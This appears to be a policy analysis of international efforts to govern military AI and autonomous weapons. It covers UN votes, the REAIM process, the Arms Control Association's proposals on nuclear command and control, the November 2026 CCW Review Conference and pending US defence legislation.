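The US position at the UN shifted in the same direction. In 2024 the United States supported a resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea, the two governments behind REAIM. In 2025 it voted against the next one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The main new step in the 2025 resolution was three days of informal talks. American diplomats said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. The General Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5.

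The United States also joined Britain, France and Russia in opposing a separate resolution demanding human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to the United Nations record of the vote. This does not prove that the United States, Britain and France have abandoned their 2022 commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, because the resolution covered whole command systems, not only the decision to launch. But it does show that governments may keep a national policy and still refuse to affirm it in an international text.

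The informal talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, called them the first of their kind under UN auspices and noted that the United States did not attend. Participants discussed the American use of Maven in Iran, and many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment and increase the danger to civilians. Participants considered measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and information exchanges. They did not agree on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Most thought further talks would be useful.

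The American absence was a particular loss for this discussion because other governments had questions about a system in wartime use, and the United States had the most relevant experience for answering them.

### What has continued

Interest in the subject remains strong. The A Coruña summit attracted 1,200 participants, and UN representatives there started work on a catalogue of voluntary measures for AI companies that supply armed forces, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. UNIDIR also ran sessions on putting the principles into practice (UNIDIR, 2026). The United States and China both sent delegations, though Horowitz and Kahn noted that these were much smaller than in Seoul. In June, Kenya announced that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, after RSIS had expressed doubts about whether there would be another.

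Horowitz and Kahn argue that middle powers should carry on without worrying much about whether Washington and Beijing take part. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain built the process, which could take over the Declaration's work of helping other armed forces use AI safely. This is a reasonable plan for states that want technical help or lack procedures. It offers little to those worried about the armed forces with the most advanced systems, unless the practices of smaller forces eventually influence the larger ones.

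Support for a UN process is broader still. Just Security reported that most states at the Geneva talks wanted a new forum open to every UN member, and that China was supportive. Russia was willing to talk if every decision required consensus. On 30 October 2026, 171 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a third Dutch and South Korean resolution, five more than had voted for the previous one in the same committee. The new resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military AI (Nguyen, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). However, a vote for more dialogue commits a government to very little. In November the CCW talks also ended with an agreement to keep talking, and left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

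### Staying out, dropping out and breaking a promise

India, Israel and Russia are on neither the 2023 list nor the Spanish one. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russian diplomats in Geneva called REAIM "destructive". China has never joined the Declaration. These absences limit what the voluntary texts can achieve, but they do not show that voluntary promises fail to hold, because these governments never made those promises.

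The best-documented failure of the voluntary commitments is that states dropped out. China endorsed the first REAIM document but neither of the next two. The United States endorsed the first two, declined the third and suspended its own initiative. A state normally has to give formal notice to leave a treaty, but Washington could let the Declaration lapse without notifying anyone, and the text did not entitle the other endorsers to an explanation.

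No public evidence shows that a state has violated a REAIM commitment on the use of AI, but the wording would make a violation hard to prove. A government that has promised to "work to ensure" human accountability can nearly always say that it is still working on it. A breach of the Declaration in the Minab strike would also be hard to prove, because the Pentagon still holds the relevant records.

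The clearest apparent breach is of the pledge by endorsing states to continue discussing the Declaration and to encourage others to join. The United States can hardly be doing either while its work on the Declaration is suspended. Klare had warned of states claiming to follow the Declaration while violating it, but the United States has openly stopped promoting it, with no obvious consequences.

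## The binding rules the Association asked for

In May 2024, fifteen months after calling the Declaration inadequate, the Association told the United Nations which rules it wanted instead. The General Assembly had instructed the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons, and the Association replied with its *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024). Because the Association works mainly on nuclear weapons, it argued largely from the danger of nuclear war.

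### A ban, and regulation for the rest

The Association asked for binding international law to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and automated battlefield command systems "operating outside of continuous human supervision when in combat". Such command systems are software that predicts an enemy's moves, chooses a response and sends orders straight to military units. The Association also asked states to regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, so that armed forces use them lawfully and people remain responsible and accountable.

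The submission does not define "fully autonomous" or "supervision". In *Engaging the Younger Generations*, a 2026 fact sheet for the Association, Clarke distinguishes a person "in the loop", who selects and authorises each target, from a person "on the loop", who can stop an attack but need not approve it. A fully automated system has no person in either role. If the Association meant the same thing in 2024, its ban would not cover a weapon that picks its own targets while a person supervises and can intervene.

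A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Association's rule bans it if it picks the target with nobody watching, but allows it, subject to regulation, if an operator follows its video feed and can call off the attack. The same model could therefore be legal on one flight and illegal on the next, and enemy jamming could cut off the operator during a flight. A workable treaty would probably have to require the munition to abort when it loses contact.

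The ban would not cover decision-support software whose suggestions a human approves, because a person supervises it. The software might also go unregulated, since the second part of the rule covers lethal weapons and the software is not a weapon. This looks like an oversight, because elsewhere in the submission the Association warned about AI in battlefield decision-support systems. Human approval also doesn't guarantee human judgment. The United States, which opposes a ban, argued in its own 2024 submission to the Secretary-General that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, even with full control over the weapon.

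The rule is least suited to drone swarms that track missile submarines. An unarmed swarm is not a weapon, so neither part of the rule clearly applies to it, even though its ability to find submarines makes it dangerous. An armed swarm would need continuous supervision, which is hard to provide because radio signals barely penetrate water. The general rule would permit even an armed swarm if it were adequately supervised. The Association addressed missions against nuclear forces in a separate, much stricter recommendation.

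### Two routes to nuclear war

The first route to nuclear escalation that the Association describes is through command software. In a conventional war between major powers, each side's software would estimate the enemy's intentions, choose a countermove and send out orders with little human oversight. The other side's software would respond in turn, and the exchange could escalate towards nuclear use without any leader deciding to escalate.

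The Arms Control Association wrote that many states were probably developing AI to help with parts of their nuclear early warning and launch systems, such as interpreting a possible missile launch, although analysts did not think any nuclear power was giving software control of its nuclear forces. The Association wanted AI in these systems kept physically disconnected from launch authority. It saw these uses of AI as another reason for states to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which leave leaders little time to discover a mistake.

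The second route starts with conventional weapons. Missile submarines and road-mobile missiles can survive a first strike because they are hard to find. If swarms of autonomous drones seemed able to find them, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, it might then put its nuclear weapons on higher alert even if no attack had taken place, which makes accidental or hasty use more likely. The Association also feared that a drone on an observation mission might attack without authorisation, or on a mistaken order from a central AI, and that the victim would take this for the start of a strategic attack.

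Both routes are plausible, but the submission cites analysts' research and no actual incident. In a September 2026 editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wrote that India launched such an attack on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. He gave no details, and Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the episode is at most evidence that states will take the risk. The second route depends more on detection than on autonomy. Remotely piloted drones that could reliably find submarines would cause much the same alarm, and the general ban would not cover them.

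### What it recommended

The Association wanted the General Assembly to call on nuclear-armed states to ensure that only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These states would also build automated "tripwires" into their command systems to block any action leading to nuclear use unless a person had approved it. AI that runs conventional operations would be unable to give instructions to nuclear weapons systems. Unlike a promise, a tripwire could work even when officers are rushed or careless. But rivals could not confirm that it existed without access to some of a state's most secret systems.

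The Association asked all states to keep uninterrupted human control over conventional missions against nuclear forces and to "forego integration with AI systems altogether". This would cover the submarine-hunting swarm, at least if it was armed. It may also cover too much, because the recommendation applies to any autonomous weapon "potentially involved" in such a mission, and navies could use the same drones against both missile submarines and ordinary submarines.

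The third recommendation was for a UN expert body to study which algorithms states use in nuclear command and control, what dangers they pose and whether some roles should never go to an algorithm. It is the least demanding for governments, since they could take part without giving up any system.

The Association was less strict about the legal form of the nuclear commitments. It quoted the 2022 American promise to keep a human "in the loop" and a Chinese ambassador's call in March 2024 for weapons to stay under human control. It judged such assurances helpful but "insufficient". It still asked the nuclear powers for similar unilateral statements, but said a joint statement by China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States would be more ambitious and more effective. It called UN endorsement of basic norms on launch decisions the most pressing priority.

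These positions are consistent if statements are a first step towards law, as in Klare's five-step plan. Still, on the danger that worried it most, the Association was willing to start with the kind of voluntary norm it had found inadequate in the Declaration.

### Why a human "in the loop" is not enough

Governments have since come close to agreeing on that norm. According to Clarke, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) have in some form affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. But the governments have not agreed on definitions or constraints, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to apply the principle. The 2026 NPT Review Conference did not address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's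 *Emerging Technology* page.

In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, an August 2026 newsletter from the Arms Control Association, Kimball called the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". He attributed this judgment to research by the Association and others.

His September editorial explains why. A promise that a human will decide does not address three risks. Even if a president makes the final decision alone, AI may already have filtered the information and drawn up the list of options. Faster warfare shortens the time for thought, and leaders under stress may trust a machine's confident-sounding answer over their own judgment.

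Kimball still wants a formal commitment to human control, "ideally a binding agreement". He also proposes:

- technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which resemble the tripwires of 2024;
- an end to postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation, and agreement that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack;
- regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations and what they have done to reduce the risks;
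- independent audits.

The reports and audits are new since the 2024 submission, and they would help outsiders check whether a state was complying. They are also the hardest to imagine in practice, because nuclear-armed states guard their command systems closely and Kimball does not explain who would audit them or what the auditors would see.

### Rival drafts and the consensus rule

The Association's proposals on autonomous weapons could advance sooner because the CCW expert group already existed. Klare reported that states brought two competing approaches to the group in March 2023. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain wanted to treat autonomous weapons as lawful if states took effective measures to prevent violations of international humanitarian law. Austria wanted to prohibit weapons that lack effective human control at all times and that select and attack people in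 a way that violates their dignity.

The American draft has two parts, like the Association's rule, but separates prohibited weapons from permitted ones differently. As the United States explained it in 2024, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Forces could rely on other autonomous weapons in good faith and with due diligence. Whether a given use was lawful might depend on the weapon's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation.

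The two sides differ most clearly over accurate but unsupervised weapons, which the American draft could allow and the Association would ban. American officials argue that new bans could hold back precise weapons and leave armies with older ones that endanger more civilians. This is a serious objection to a ban meant to protect civilians, but a weaker answer to the Association's nuclear argument, because more accurate weapons are a greater threat to another state's missile launchers.

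The expert group could not settle the matter because it needed consensus. In 2023 CCW members extended its work to 2026 and told it to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". At its August 2024 session, India, Israel, Russia and the United States still opposed language they considered too restrictive, according to Klare and Liang. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control and said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

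### The General Assembly and the 2026 target

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block it. Its December 2023 resolution led to the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), for which the Association wrote its submission. In the report, states disagreed even on whether they needed to define these weapons before negotiating. Several insisted that human input was not enough if it made no real difference to how a weapon selects or attacks a target.

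In the report, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that both lack human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Read literally, this ban is narrower than the Association's, which would cover an unsupervised weapon even if armed forces could use it lawfully. Klare and Liang reported a count by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, in which 47 of 58 submissions from states or groups of states supported some form of prohibition or regulation. The campaign listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States as opposed or undecided.

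On 2 December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations in New York in 2025. Klare reported that these would last two days in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who had helped shape the resolution, regretted that it did not focus more explicitly on regulation. In the autumn 2026 session, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

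A majority in the Assembly could start treaty negotiations over Russian and American objections, but it could not make either country join the resulting treaty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came about this way, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

For a time, the CCW seemed to be making progress. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide the next step. Guterres urged it to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

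A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty, gives a detailed account of how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

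The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Talks among 128 countries will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But it leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any one state can still block the instrument.

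CNA attributed the weakened agreement to opposition from both Russia and the United States, and Løvold described both countries as chipping away at the text. In his account of the final night, though, only Russia refused the word "negotiate". The CCW can no longer meet Guterres's target of a treaty by 2026.

### What would bind the US military

American forces could come under binding rules sooner through domestic law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that includes rules on autonomous weapons. Liang reported in Arms Control Today that a person would have to be able to supervise each system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

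The committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require the defense secretary to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons (U.S. Senate, 2026), which comes close to the Association's "continuous human supervision". But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the Association is cautious about the weapons themselves.

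In June, President Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described the two directives as a turn towards caution. Klare dates the memorandum to 6 June, while Liang dates it to 5 June.

| Measure | Main provisions | Would it bind the US military? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Human judgment, supervision and manual control; records of targeting; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes, if Congress enacts it |
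| House committee's version | The Pentagon updates its own policy and considers many of the same issues | It would have to revise the policy, but would keep most of the choice over its content |
| Executive order of 2 June | Developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release | It instructs government agencies but is not a rule on the use of force |
| National security memorandum | Rigorous testing of AI systems; no unlawful surveillance of citizens; a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 | Yes, as an order from the president, who can change it |

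The memorandum could loosen the rules on autonomous weapons, depending on how the Pentagon rewrites the Directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a January Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate bill would put that phrase into law, so neither the president nor the defense secretary could remove it alone.

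The United States told the Secretary-General in 2024 that "appropriate" had no fixed meaning and that less human involvement might sometimes be more appropriate. The bill's detailed requirements for supervision and record-keeping would therefore probably constrain the Pentagon more than its general standard would. The nuclear clause does not meet Kimball's objection, because it covers only the launch decision and AI could still shape what leaders see beforehand. According to Liang, the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

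Congress had still not settled the matter in the autumn. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final defence bill, and in November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary still cited the Senate's version by its bill number.
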